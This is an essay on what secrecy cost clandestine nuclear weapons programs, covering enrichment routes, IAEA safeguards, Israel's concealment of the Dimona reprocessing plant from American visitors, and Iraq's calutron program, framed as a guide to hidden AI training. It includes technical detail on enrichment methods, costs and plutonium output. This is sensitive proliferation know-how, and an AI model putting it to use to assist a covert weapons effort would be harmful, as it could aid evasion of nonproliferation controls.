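# What secrecy cost clandestine nuclear weapons programs, and what that suggests about hiding AI training

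## Why secret nuclear programs give up speed and scale

A clandestine nuclear weapons program is a government's effort to build nuclear weapons, or the means of making them, while hiding the work from other governments and international inspectors. Secrecy became the usual way to seek the bomb after China became the fifth nuclear power with its first test in 1964. From then until at least the early 1990s, no country openly advertised that it was developing a nuclear weapon, according to *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Israel, Iraq, Libya, Iran, South Africa and Syria all concealed nuclear work, with very different methods and results.

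Governments made sacrifices to keep their nuclear weapons programs secret. A state that wants to avoid detection may build a smaller plant than it can afford, or choose a method that wastes electricity but uses parts nobody is watching for. Arms control depends on how large these sacrifices are, because the more a cheater gives up to stay hidden, the less of a threat it is. If governments agreed to limit large AI training runs, anyone who meant to cheat would face a similar choice between working fast and staying hidden.

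### The material is harder than the bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice that means plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium that is at least 20% the isotope uranium-235; weapons usually use about 90%. Making this material is the hardest and most expensive part of a weapons program. The Office of Technology Assessment reported an estimate that a minimal program, run openly and producing about one plutonium bomb a year, would cost between $120 million and $300 million in 1992 dollars. Designing and building the first weapons accounted for only $20 million to $65 million of that.

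Producing the fissile material is also the most conspicuous part of a weapons program, so a government hiding a program mostly has to hide the production plants. Weapon design and component testing leave few traces, but reactors and enrichment plants are large and have power connections, supply lines and staff. Arms control specialists call any such observable trace a signature.

One way to get the material is to use a reactor, where neutrons turn part of the common isotope uranium-238 into plutonium. A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a small 30-megawatt reactor yields around 10 kg a year, enough for one or two weapons. Workers must then chemically extract the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The chemistry has been public since the 1950s, but the fuel is so radioactive that a reprocessing plant needs shielding and remote-handling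 equipment, and even a small plant would probably take three to four years to build.

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a small reactor and reprocessing plant would probably cost less than enrichment for a country starting from nothing and working openly. But a reactor gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect, and a reprocessing plant in a country with no commercial use for plutonium is a fairly clear sign of a weapons program. A government determined to hide both might have to build underground, which would eliminate the cost advantage.

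### Enrichment and its measure

The other route starts from natural uranium, which contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical and slightly more than 1% heavier, so most enrichment methods sort atoms by this small difference in mass. Few of these methods enrich uranium much in a single pass, so a plant links many stages into a cascade. Each stage sends its slightly richer product to the next stage and its poorer waste back to the previous one.

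Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The SWU is not a unit of energy. It expresses how thoroughly a plant has sorted a mixture, given the amounts and concentrations that go in and come out. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula:

separative work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

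P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. Making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, takes more than 200 kg of feed and, by the formula, about 193 SWU. A kilogram of ordinary reactor fuel, at 3%, takes only 3.4 SWU.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of HEU as a "significant quantity", its benchmark for a possible bomb. Producing that much takes a little under 5,000 SWU, while producing a year's fuel for one large commercial power reactor takes more than 100,000. A plant that could arm a country would be tiny by the standards of the nuclear power industry, which is one reason it can be hidden.

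The methods differ enormously in what they require. The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 figures, along with the steady power each method would need for 4,000 SWU a year, somewhat less than it takes to produce one significant quantity.

| Method | Stages to reach 90% | kWh per SWU | Power for 4,000 SWU a year | Main obstacles for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (gas passes through porous barriers) | 3,500–4,000 | 2,500 | 1,200 kW | Barriers and large corrosion-resistant compressors, long under export control |
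| Gas centrifuge (gas spins in a fast cylinder) | 40–90 | 100–200 | 50–100 kW | Strong, precise rotors; all components long under export control |
| Aerodynamic (gas turns at high speed in nozzles or tubes) | 540–1,100 | 3,600–4,000 | 1,800–2,000 kW | Very fine manufacturing or proprietary designs |
| Chemical exchange (isotopes divide between chemical compounds) | 5,000–16,000 | 150–600 | 75–300 kW | Proprietary resins, catalysts and know-how |
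| Calutron (a magnetic field bends a beam of ions) | 2–3 | 20,000–30,000 | 10,000–15,000 kW | Large magnets and ion sources, but few long-controlled parts |

The stage counts for chemical exchange are less of an obstacle than they seem, because a single column can hold hundreds of effective stages. The calutron figure comes from American machines of the Second World War, and improved ones might use 3,000 to 4,000 kWh per SWU. The office also listed laser methods, which might achieve high enrichment in a few steps. But the most advanced countries had needed more than two decades to bring them beyond the laboratory.

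Iraq chose calutrons in the 1980s even though they need at least a hundred times as much electricity per SWU as centrifuges. The last column of the table helps to explain why. Magnets and high-voltage supplies had so many civilian uses that exporters did not control them, whereas a foreign order for centrifuge rotors could raise suspicion. A centrifuge program is therefore most exposed while it is buying parts, whereas a calutron program is most exposed once its plant is running, because of the power it draws. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, close to the figure for a food-service building, compared with 10,000 for gaseous diffusion.

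Centrifuges have also become easier to make, which makes it harder to generalize about what programs give up for secrecy. American officials saw the danger early. According to a declassified contractor's report published by the National Security Archive (2012), a small clandestine centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. Kemp (2014) goes further in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, arguing that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled parts. Kemp estimates that a plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

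If that is right, a competent state can now hide an enrichment plant while losing very little efficiency. That competence can be hard to acquire, though. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, but Iraq's centrifuge effort, which began in 1987, floundered until German engineers helped.

### What inspectors looked for

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and regular inspections the IAEA uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use. Wood and colleagues describe their purpose as detecting misuse early enough for governments to intervene, and so deterring it. The safeguards themselves cannot physically stop misuse.

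Before 1991, inspectors checked what states had declared. Treaty members had to declare everything, but the treaty did not give inspectors what the Office of Technology Assessment called a "hunting license" to look for what was missing. The IAEA could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but by late 1993 it had carried out none outside Iraq, and North Korea had refused its first request. Countries that never joined the treaty, such as Israel, India and Pakistan, had no obligation to open all their plants to inspection.

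This arrangement made cheating at a declared plant unattractive, so the obvious alternative was a separate, secret plant. The office concluded in 1993 that covert domestic production was probably a greater danger than diversion from inspected sites. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) likewise found that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but that these checks did not cover possible undeclared stocks and production.

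The discovery of Iraq's nuclear program after the 1991 Gulf War prompted reforms to export controls and inspections. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, extended its controls to 65 categories of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and give inspectors broader access, including to places where they have declared no nuclear material.

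Inspectors also gained better instruments. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1995 that sampling air, water and soil for telltale substances could greatly improve the detection of undeclared work at known sites, and could significantly raise the chances of finding unknown ones. Two decades later, the prospects for finding unknown sites looked weaker. According to *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system, and long-term verification would have to rely on other methods because countermeasures were possible. Such sensors may well miss a hidden plant that is small and leaks little. It is harder to hide the plant from defectors, suppliers and intelligence services, and the longer the program takes, the more time they have to notice it.

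### Who hides, and why it slows them down

The political scientist Vipin Narang built a theory around that exposure. Most scholars had studied why states want nuclear weapons, but in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) studied how they try to get them. He distinguished four strategies: hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. In his later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, a state's strategy follows from the answers to a series of questions about its position. Shaw (2022) lists those questions in order in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*.

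A state hedges if it faces no acute threat, if a great power has formally promised to defend it, or if its leaders cannot agree on building a bomb. It develops useful technology but stops short of a weapon, as Japan has done. If a threatened state has no such protector and no serious dissent at home, its strategy depends on who could stop it. A country too strong for others to coerce or attack can sprint, which means building openly and as fast as it can, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. A weaker country may find a major power that tolerates its program, which Narang calls sheltered pursuit. Washington tolerated Pakistan's program while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Any other state in this position has to hide, which in Narang's sense means putting secrecy before speed.

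A vulnerable state hides its nuclear program because it expects discovery to bring sanctions, sabotage or an air strike. It accepts delay in exchange for a better chance of finishing, but delay also gives outsiders more time to find the program. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a country that needs too much time, money or expertise runs a greater risk of exposure and may give up.

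A hypothetical example shows how the two effects offset each other. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance each year of discovering a program that needs five years. It will finish undetected about 59% of the time. A quieter version that halves the yearly risk but takes ten years does almost no better, at 60%. Going slowly helps only if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the schedule. With a yearly risk of 2%, the ten-year program would finish undetected 82% of the time. This supports treating delay as a goal of policy, as Narang does, because slowing a hidden program without making it quieter gives outsiders more time to find it.

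The historical record seems to support this. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article on the book, counts 19 states that tried to build nuclear weapons and 10 that succeeded. Six of the successes were sprinters and three had shelter. *Seeking The Bomb*, a review by Switzer (2024), counts ten hiders, of which only South Africa succeeded. That low success rate does not isolate the effect of hiding, because states hide when they are weak or isolated, and such states would have struggled to build a bomb under any strategy.

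The theory also leaves out most of the engineering. Narang sorts states by political aim and sets aside technical choices such as uranium or plutonium. One academic review of *Seeking the Bomb* called that decision clever, but Shaw considers the book's scant attention to science and industry a weakness. His objection is serious for anyone estimating how much secrecy slows a program, because a hider may work slowly either because it fears discovery or because its engineers cannot make a rotor that stays in one piece. States that are not hiders also conceal things. Narang classes Israel as a sheltered pursuer, yet Israel went to great trouble to mislead its American visitors. The typology is a good guide to which states will want secrecy, but a much weaker guide to how much speed and scale they will give up for it.

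### The concealment premium

The concealment premium is the extra money and time a state spends, and the output it loses, because it keeps its program secret. The baseline is an open program by the same state, using the technology it could obtain.

The most familiar effect of secrecy is higher spending. Tunnels cost more than ordinary building sites, and buying through front companies and middlemen costs more than ordering directly from the manufacturer. Secrecy also causes delays, which are harder to put a price on. Scientists who cannot consult experienced foreigners may spend years on designs that an adviser would have told them to drop.

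Nuclear plants become much cheaper per bomb as they grow. The Office of Technology Assessment put the investment for a reactor of several hundred megawatts at $400 million to $1 billion, and a 400-megawatt reactor could supply 10 to 20 weapons a year. The minimal program described above cost about a third as much and supplied one or two a year. A state that stays small to avoid notice may spend less in total but build far fewer weapons, a loss that is easy to overlook because it never appears in a budget.

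A hidden program can also lose its buildings and staff in a single night if another government finds and bombs it, whereas an open program that runs into trouble still has both. Even a program that survives carries this risk for as long as it stays hidden, so a leader weighing the decision in advance has to count the risk as a disadvantage.

Because the definition refers to the technology a state could obtain, it doesn't attribute every extra expense to secrecy. The office estimated that a centrifuge plant making 300 kg of HEU a year would cost $100 million to $500 million, excluding research and development, and that a calutron plant making 15 kg a year would cost at least $200 million. Per kilogram of yearly output, the calutrons cost at least eight times as much. If exporters would have refused to sell the state centrifuge parts in any case, it would have had to use calutrons even in an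 open program, and the difference is due to export controls rather than secrecy. The two causes are hard to separate, because exporters would often sell a plant to a buyer who accepted inspectors, which a weapons program could not do.

The open program in the comparison is also partly hypothetical. The Office of Technology Assessment called its own cost estimate for an open program unrealistically low, because few if any countries would dare to start one openly. It also said that a clandestine program can cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal open one, but this often-repeated range reflects inexperience and far larger ambitions as well as secrecy.

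Secret programs were often slow, but in every case it is hard to tell how much of the delay secrecy caused, because many nuclear projects that nobody hid were slow too. Pakistan began a large reprocessing plant with French help in the 1970s and apparently abandoned it after France withdrew. Argentina suspended work on a small one in 1990. Governments run out of money, change their minds, appoint poor managers or pursue several technologies at once, and any of these can add years to a secret program as well. The best evidence would come from a state that built the same machines twice, first secretly and then openly, and a few states have come close to doing that.

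## Israel's Dimona reactor and the American visits of the 1960s

Israel made the plutonium for its first nuclear weapons at a research center near Dimona, in the Negev Desert, that American scientists toured about once a year. The United States had known since 1960 that Israel was building a reactor there, so Israel could no longer hide the reactor itself. Instead it hid the reactor's purpose and, above all, the underground plant that extracted plutonium from the used fuel. Dimona is therefore the main case of concealment inside a site that outsiders could visit.

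### One secret inside another

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, started the project in the mid-to-late 1950s, and in 1957 France secretly agreed to help build the complex. According to Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, the agreement included a reprocessing plant on six underground levels, which very few people on either side knew about. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli program, and William Burr of the National Security Archive have edited the main collections of declassified documents on Dimona.

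Israel bought the reprocessing plant separately, from the French company Saint-Gobain, according to *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), one of those collections, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. President Charles de Gaulle twice ordered an end to French help between 1958 and 1960, but key nuclear officials ignored him, according to Perkovich's *The Sampson Option* (2006), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an eventual compromise, the French government stopped work on the reactor while private companies kept their contracts, so Saint-Gobain could go on building the reprocessing plant, the most incriminating part of the complex, after France had officially withdrawn.

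This part of the account comes from French testimony and journalism rather than declassified American files. The journalist Pierre Péan published details of the deal between France and Israel in the early 1980s. In 1986 Francis Perrin, who had run France's atomic energy commission from 1951 to 1970, confirmed that the two countries had planned Dimona from the start as a complete weapons complex.

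### How Washington found the reactor

An American U-2 spy plane photographed a fenced construction site near Dimona in 1958, but Washington did not identify it as a reactor until 1960. That summer an American corporate official told US diplomats about the project, according to documents published by the National Security Archive in 2015. In September the US ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew past in a helicopter, and someone on board asked what the big construction site was. Their host, the Israeli treasury official Addy Cohen, said it was a textile plant. When Americans asked him about this in December, he replied, "that was our story at the time." In an interview published by Cohen and Burr (2015), Addy Cohen later described improvising the textile plant story. Israeli officials also called the site a "metallurgical research installation."

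On December 2, 1960, a joint committee of the American intelligence agencies reported that the Dimona project included both a large reactor and a plutonium separation (reprocessing) plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, know of no other American intelligence report that reached this conclusion so plainly. In an estimate six days later, the CIA concluded that producing plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site, but it did not rule out research and electricity as other purposes. From 1961 until at least 1967, American analysts assumed in their estimates that Israel would need to make a new political decision before it could build a separation plant. Burr and Cohen cannot explain why the December 2 finding disappeared, unless officials shared it with only a few people.

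Analysts thought they would have about two years' warning between a decision to build the plant and its completion, so the visiting scientists looked for signs that Israel planned to build one when it was already doing so.

On December 21, 1960, Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. In May 1961, Dimona's director, Manes Pratt, told the first American visitors that the reactor was also a step toward nuclear power. Later that month Ben-Gurion told President Kennedy that Israel planned a small pilot plant for reprocessing in three or four years. Ben-Gurion hedged his assurances, and the historian Zaki Shalom, quoted in Geronik (2018), believes he did so to prevent Kennedy from accusing him of outright deceit if the truth came out.

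### Bargaining over access

Kennedy wanted scientists to visit twice a year because an annual visitor could miss an entire load of fuel. State Department officials said a research reactor would discharge its fuel about every two years, but a reactor making as much weapons plutonium as possible would do so about every six months. The second American visit to Dimona, in September 1962, had lasted only 45 minutes.

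Letters published by the National Security Archive show that Kennedy began pressing Israel hard in the spring of 1963 to allow American visits to Dimona. His bluntest letter reached Levi Eshkol on July 5, days after Eshkol had replaced Ben-Gurion as prime minister. Kennedy warned that America's commitment to Israel "could be seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Eshkol replied about seven weeks later. He accepted visits in principle but never committed to the two a year that Kennedy wanted.

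American teams visited Dimona in 1961 and 1962, then once a year from 1964 to 1969. In 2025, Cohen and Burr put the total at eight visits, although they had earlier written of nine teams. Both governments kept the visits quiet. National Security Archive documents include instructions for one team to say, if anyone asked, that Dimona was one of several installations on its tour.

Before the visit of January 1965, the State Department asked for two full days on site, access to operating records, independent measurements and the right to verify the location of any plutonium. Eshkol refused, insisting that the Americans were guests rather than inspectors. Washington did not push back, according to *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021). The team got about ten hours, an hour less than the year before, and had to leave before it had seen inside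 every building.

American officials knew that such a visit could prove little. In 1963 Algie Wells of the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that scientists without access to the internal records could not rule out military use of Dimona's materials. But the US government also wanted the visits because a clean report would help it reassure President Nasser of Egypt that Israel was not building a bomb.

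### What the visitors concluded

The table compares the teams' conclusions with what Cohen and Burr now believe was happening. The conclusions come from declassified reports, but much of the last column relies on later testimony.

| Visit | What the Americans concluded | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Israel had concealed nothing from them | Building the reactor |
| January 1964 | Israel would need two or three years to make a device after deciding to do so | Building the underground reprocessing plant |
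| January 1965 | A weapons program was not a near-term possibility | Completing the plant |
| 1966 | There was a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium since the last visit | Starting to produce weapons-grade plutonium |
| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant existed or was under construction | About a month from assembling its first devices |

In 1964 the Israelis showed the American team an empty space, about 50 feet square, and said they had postponed the pilot reprocessing plant planned for it. In 1965 Pratt told the visitors that the used fuel would probably go back to France. Cohen and Burr write that Israel never returned any of it and instead reprocessed the reactor core every six months.

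Edwin Kintner, an American nuclear engineer who took part in at least two visits, described a thorough search in *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller* (1994). He said that the teams spent a full day at Dimona each time and that the director drove them wherever they wanted to go, once sending for the key to a locked warehouse. Kintner and a colleague climbed 50 or 60 feet down a ladder with a Geiger counter to check a waste tank, and found too little radioactivity for it to contain reprocessing waste. The Israelis also showed his team a film of used fuel leaving for France, and the CIA confirmed that a ship had made such a delivery. When Miller told him that the underground plant had been running during his visits, Kintner refused to believe it. His memory was unreliable on other points, as he wrongly thought his visits had been the first two, but his disbelief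 shows how convincing the tour had been.

In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the US embassy that Israel had finished or would soon finish a separation plant at Dimona, that the reactor was running at full capacity, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, doubted that timetable but asked the next visiting team to investigate. Cohen and Burr do not know whether anyone showed the team Hughes's memo. The team visited in late April and found nothing. About a month later, as war with its Arab neighbors approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices.

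### The false control room and the bricked-up lifts

The evidence for the deception is stronger than the evidence for its best-known details. Hersh (1991), an American investigative journalist, wrote in *The Samson Option* that the Israelis built a false control room, where computer-driven instruments imitated a 24-megawatt reactor at full power while the real reactor ran at much higher power. Cohen and Burr trace this claim to anonymous Israeli sources whom Hersh interviewed.

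Parts of Hersh's account conflict with the documents. Hersh wrote that Floyd Culler of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the first inspection in 1962 and that the teams spent days at Dimona. But the 1962 visit lasted 45 minutes, and according to the notes to Kintner's interview, Culler first went in 1965. The reactor did not start up until July 1963 at the earliest, so a control room showing it at full power in 1962 would have exposed the deception. The Israelis could still have used a false control room on later visits. Culler told Hersh that the trick was technically possible, but that doesn't mean he remembered anything suspicious. In 1994 Miller told Kintner that French, Israeli and American sources had all described elaborate deceptions, including a reactor simulator, but the published transcript doesn't name those sources.

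The story of the bricked-up lifts also comes from Hersh's book, which says that the Israelis routinely walled off the lifts to the underground levels before foreigners arrived, and that Culler's official reports mentioned freshly plastered walls. Kintner, who said he and Culler had written the reports together, did not remember any such remark. Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who exposed the plant in 1986, could not have seen the lifts being walled off, because he started work there several years after the last visit.

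An Israeli document provides stronger evidence of deliberate concealment. It records that in September 1963 Eshkol told senior cabinet colleagues he feared visiting American scientists would discover the reprocessing plant, then under construction. Much of what the Israelis told the visitors about the used fuel and the pilot plant, as recorded in the American reports, was also misleading. The control room and the walled-off lifts are plausible additions, but the visits' failure can be explained without them. The scientists had a day at most, no operating records, no right to verify plutonium and no idea that the reprocessing plant existed. Kintner's team concluded that the used fuel in the cooling pool held enough plutonium for one or two weapons, so a false power reading would not have hidden the reactor's potential.

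### What Vanunu revealed

Vanunu had worked for nearly ten years in the underground plant, Machon 2. According to *The Samson Option*, it looked from outside like an ordinary two-story office building, with a canteen and showers for the staff. Vanunu gave his account and 57 photographs to the London *Sunday Times*, whose article *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) reported that the plant had been supplying Israel's weapons for 20 years. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

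The plant was much larger than American intelligence had assumed. Vanunu's disclosures implied an arsenal of 100 to 200 weapons, according to *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an article on the affair, while American agencies were still estimating 24 to 30 in the early 1980s. Vanunu said the plant recovered 1.2 kg of plutonium a week for 34 weeks a year, or about 41 kg. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that would require a reactor averaging about 110 megawatts all year, more than four times the declared 24. Some American experts thought his figures described peak output and estimated normal output at 16 to 20 kg a year, still about twice what a 24-megawatt reactor could make.

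So concealment did not keep Dimona small in the long run. But Vanunu's figures date from after the visits, and he said Israel had added a cooling unit to the reactor while he worked there, so his figures are little evidence of whether Israel held back production while the Americans were still coming. The Israeli sources of 1967 said the reactor was already running at full capacity.

### What the deception cost

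Nobody has published a budget for the underground reprocessing plant. The Israelis told the 1964 team that Dimona had cost about $60 million in all, which presumably left out the plant they were hiding. Hersh quotes Pinhas Lavon, a former defense minister, complaining sarcastically in the early 1960s that the bomb was taking $500 million away from housing. Even if his figure was accurate, the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure the cost of secrecy, because an open program would also have needed a reprocessing plant. The relevant cost is the extra expense of building the plant underground. An American expert told Hersh that depth made the ventilation and ordinary construction more expensive, but did not say by how much.

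The staging probably took little effort by comparison. Cohen and Burr write that Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. Even a month of preparation for each of eight visits would have disrupted only eight months of work over eight years. In 1965 the Israelis also told the Americans that they were putting parts of the center on standby and had not yet approved a research budget. Cohen and Burr believe that this slowdown was real but served the cover story. If so, Israel gave up some civilian research to protect the weapons work.

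The delay also seems to have been short. In May 1963 American intelligence judged that Israel could explode a device in late 1965 at the earliest, and more probably in 1966, and could have a weapon that aircraft could deliver a year or two after that. Israel assembled its first devices in the late spring of 1967. The forecast is only a rough guide to how fast an open program would have moved, because the analysts didn't know about the hidden plant. Still, it suggests that secrecy delayed Israel by a year or two at most, and perhaps much less. Saint-Gobain finished the plant around 1965 after some delays, but de Gaulle's attempts to end French help may explain those delays just as well as secrecy does.

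Israel also gave up open testing. The American analysts had assumed that it would need a test, and a country that never tests has less reason to trust its designs. The other lasting burden was the risk of exposure, since one careless remark to the visitors could have lost Israel American support. Eshkol feared this, but it never happened.

### Concealment or American forbearance?

In September 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that Israel would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it about them. The visits ended that year. According to Cohen and Burr, no American president since then has acknowledged the Israeli bomb or pressed Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

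The understanding explains how Israel could keep and expand its arsenal without sanctions or further inspections, but not how Israel got the bomb, since Israel had assembled its first devices two years earlier. In the later period, Washington's choice not to act clearly mattered more than Israel's concealment, because Washington had concluded that Israel had the bomb.

It is harder to tell how much the United States held back before 1969. Cohen and Burr argue that it might have had a real chance of discovering the truth if Johnson had pressed hard for the terms Eshkol rejected. Cohen (2006), in *Israel crosses the threshold*, points to political reasons for not doing so: Israel's unique domestic support in the United States, and the awkwardness of denying Israel the ultimate defense while refusing to guarantee its borders. Culler told Hersh that he saw his own inspections as part of "finding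 ways to not reach the point of taking action." He also complained that the CIA had never told him that its photo analysts had detected digging for a reprocessing plant by 1960. The committee report of December 1960 makes that complaint more credible than it was when Hersh published it.

Israeli secrecy and American leniency reinforced each other. If Israel had admitted to the plant in 1965, Johnson would have had to confront an ally or openly accept its bomb. Because the plant stayed hidden, he could accept a one-day tour and a reassuring report. Israel therefore needed only to satisfy visitors whose government was not eager to find anything, a benefit of what Narang calls sheltered pursuit. A state could not expect to hide a plant of this size so easily from hostile inspectors who had access to records and the right to take samples.

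## Iraq's calutrons, 1981 to 1991

Between 1981 and 1991, Iraq secretly built an industry around the calutron, a machine for enriching uranium that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Jay Davis and David Kay, who had both served on the inspection teams sent to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, valued the whole nuclear weapons program at $5–10 billion and put its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers (*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, 1992). In ten years, the program produced no weapons-grade uranium. Iraq chose a wasteful method partly because it was easy to hide, but inexperience and bad management also held the program back.

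### The bombing of Osirak

In 1976 Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bought a 40-megawatt research reactor called Osirak from France. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start up, because the Israeli government was convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) reports that Iraqi scientists had estimated that the reactor could make at most 2 kg of plutonium a year, while Israeli estimates were about four times as high.

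Scholars still disagree about whether Iraq was already seeking a bomb when Israel attacked the Osirak reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded from new Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the enrichment work, told inspectors that the program could not have gone ahead without the attack, though he had an interest in blaming Israel.

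Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008) argue in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* that Iraq's interest in calutrons began before the bombing. In the spring of 1979, an Iraqi engineer sent by Jaffar visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and asked detailed questions about how an unusual large magnet was built. André Gsponer, a physicist there, concluded that Iraq was considering calutrons. One visit is thin evidence, but Albright also reports that Iraq began work on related topics in the 1970s. Most likely Iraq had studied the method before the bombing and funded it heavily only afterwards. *Operation Opera Redux*, a Modern War Institute article, describes a tenfold increase in scientists and funding.

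The bombing also gave Iraq a strong reason for secrecy. Iraq had declared Osirak to the IAEA, and Israel had destroyed it anyway, costing Iraq $750 million in hard currency. Iraq soon found it could not buy a replacement. According to Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, Iraq decided to keep any work outside safeguards strictly secret, and Saddam Hussein released Jaffar from house arrest to lead that work. Jaffar had been detained after objecting to the jailing of another nuclear scientist.

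### How a calutron works

A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of ions (electrically charged atoms) and sends it through a magnetic field in a vacuum chamber. The field bends the lighter uranium-235 ions more sharply than the uranium-238 ions, so the two land about a centimetre apart in separate collectors. One pass can raise the share of uranium-235 to 10–20%, and a second pass through a smaller machine can bring it to weapons grade.

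But very little uranium passes through each machine. Erkman and colleagues put the practical limit for an industrial beam at about 100 milliamps. A beam of that strength, running continuously, carries only about 8 kg of natural uranium a year, which contains about 55 grams of uranium-235. They estimate that a plant producing 50 kg of uranium-235 a year would need at least 1,000 machines for the first pass and about 300 for the second. The huge magnets draw power whenever the machines run, however little uranium passes through.

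A calutron also has to stop regularly. Gas flows through a centrifuge plant continuously, but calutron operators work in batches. They load the uranium, pump out the air and run the beam, then shut the machine down and open it. They must chemically extract the enriched uranium from the collectors and clean the chamber to recover the uranium that missed the collectors. This takes a great deal of labor, and the machine produces nothing until it runs again.

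The United States accepted these drawbacks in 1942 because it was at war and did not yet know whether any other method would work. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Manhattan Project built 864 calutrons for the first pass and 288 for the second. In the first half of 1945 they produced about 6 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month, including the material for the Hiroshima bomb. By mid-1945 gaseous diffusion had proved cheaper, and the United States began shutting down most of the calutrons soon after the war. The Soviet Union also built a small electromagnetic plant and lost interest once its diffusion plant worked.

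The US government then published most of the technical details in reports between 1949 and 1952, and again from 1955. Little was left to protect, because physics laboratories everywhere used the same principles and similar equipment. Officials also believed that no country would choose such an inefficient method to make uranium for weapons.

### Why Iraq chose it

In the second half of 1981 Iraqi scientists compared enrichment methods. They ranked calutrons first and gaseous diffusion second, and judged gas centrifuges too difficult. According to Albright, they favored calutrons because the open literature described the method well, its scientific problems were fairly simple, and Iraq could design and build prototypes itself. They also saw an advantage in the main equipment not being on international export control lists, and in each separator working independently, so that a breakdown in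 one would not stop the others. They recognized that calutrons would take a long time to develop and would need a lot of money and labor, and more uranium than the other methods.

Most of these advantages concern what Iraq's engineers could manage. Calutrons are large and stationary, whereas a centrifuge rotor spins at very high speed and breaks if slightly out of balance. Jaffar also knew the relevant physics from working on particle accelerators in Britain and at CERN, where large magnets, ion beams and vacuum systems are common. Davis and Kay add that electricity was cheap and abundant in Iraq, whose large hydroelectric capacity stood idle much of the time.

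The clearest evidence that fear of exposure influenced Iraq's choice of enrichment method is what Iraqi officials told inspectors about gaseous diffusion. They said they had decided against it partly because they did not think they could buy the necessary supplies without attracting attention. In Albright's account, however, failure mattered more. Iraq worked on diffusion for several years, mainly to supply partly enriched uranium to the calutrons, and cut the work back in 1987 or 1988 because it was going badly.

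The lack of export controls on calutron parts is harder to classify, because it made the parts both easier to buy and less likely to arouse suspicion. Iraq might well have chosen calutrons in 1981 even if it had not cared about secrecy, since it did not believe it could build centrifuges. Secrecy more clearly affected how Iraq bought equipment and whose help it accepted.

### Tarmiya and its twin

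Iraq built its early calutrons at Tuwaitha, the research center near Baghdad where IAEA inspectors regularly visited two declared reactors. As at Dimona, the secret work went on inside a site that outsiders could enter, in buildings they did not search.

The production plant was at Tarmiya, about 45 km north of Baghdad. A Yugoslav state company designed and built it to Iraqi requirements between 1986 and 1990, under a contract worth over $100 million. According to *EMIS Procurement* (Institute for Science and International Security, Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks series, 2003), the Iraqis told the company that the site would make heavy military equipment. The company's staff could not enter buildings they had handed over, so they never saw a calutron there. But they noticed that the Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult someone else, and wrongly guessed that a Western European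 firm was supplying the technology.

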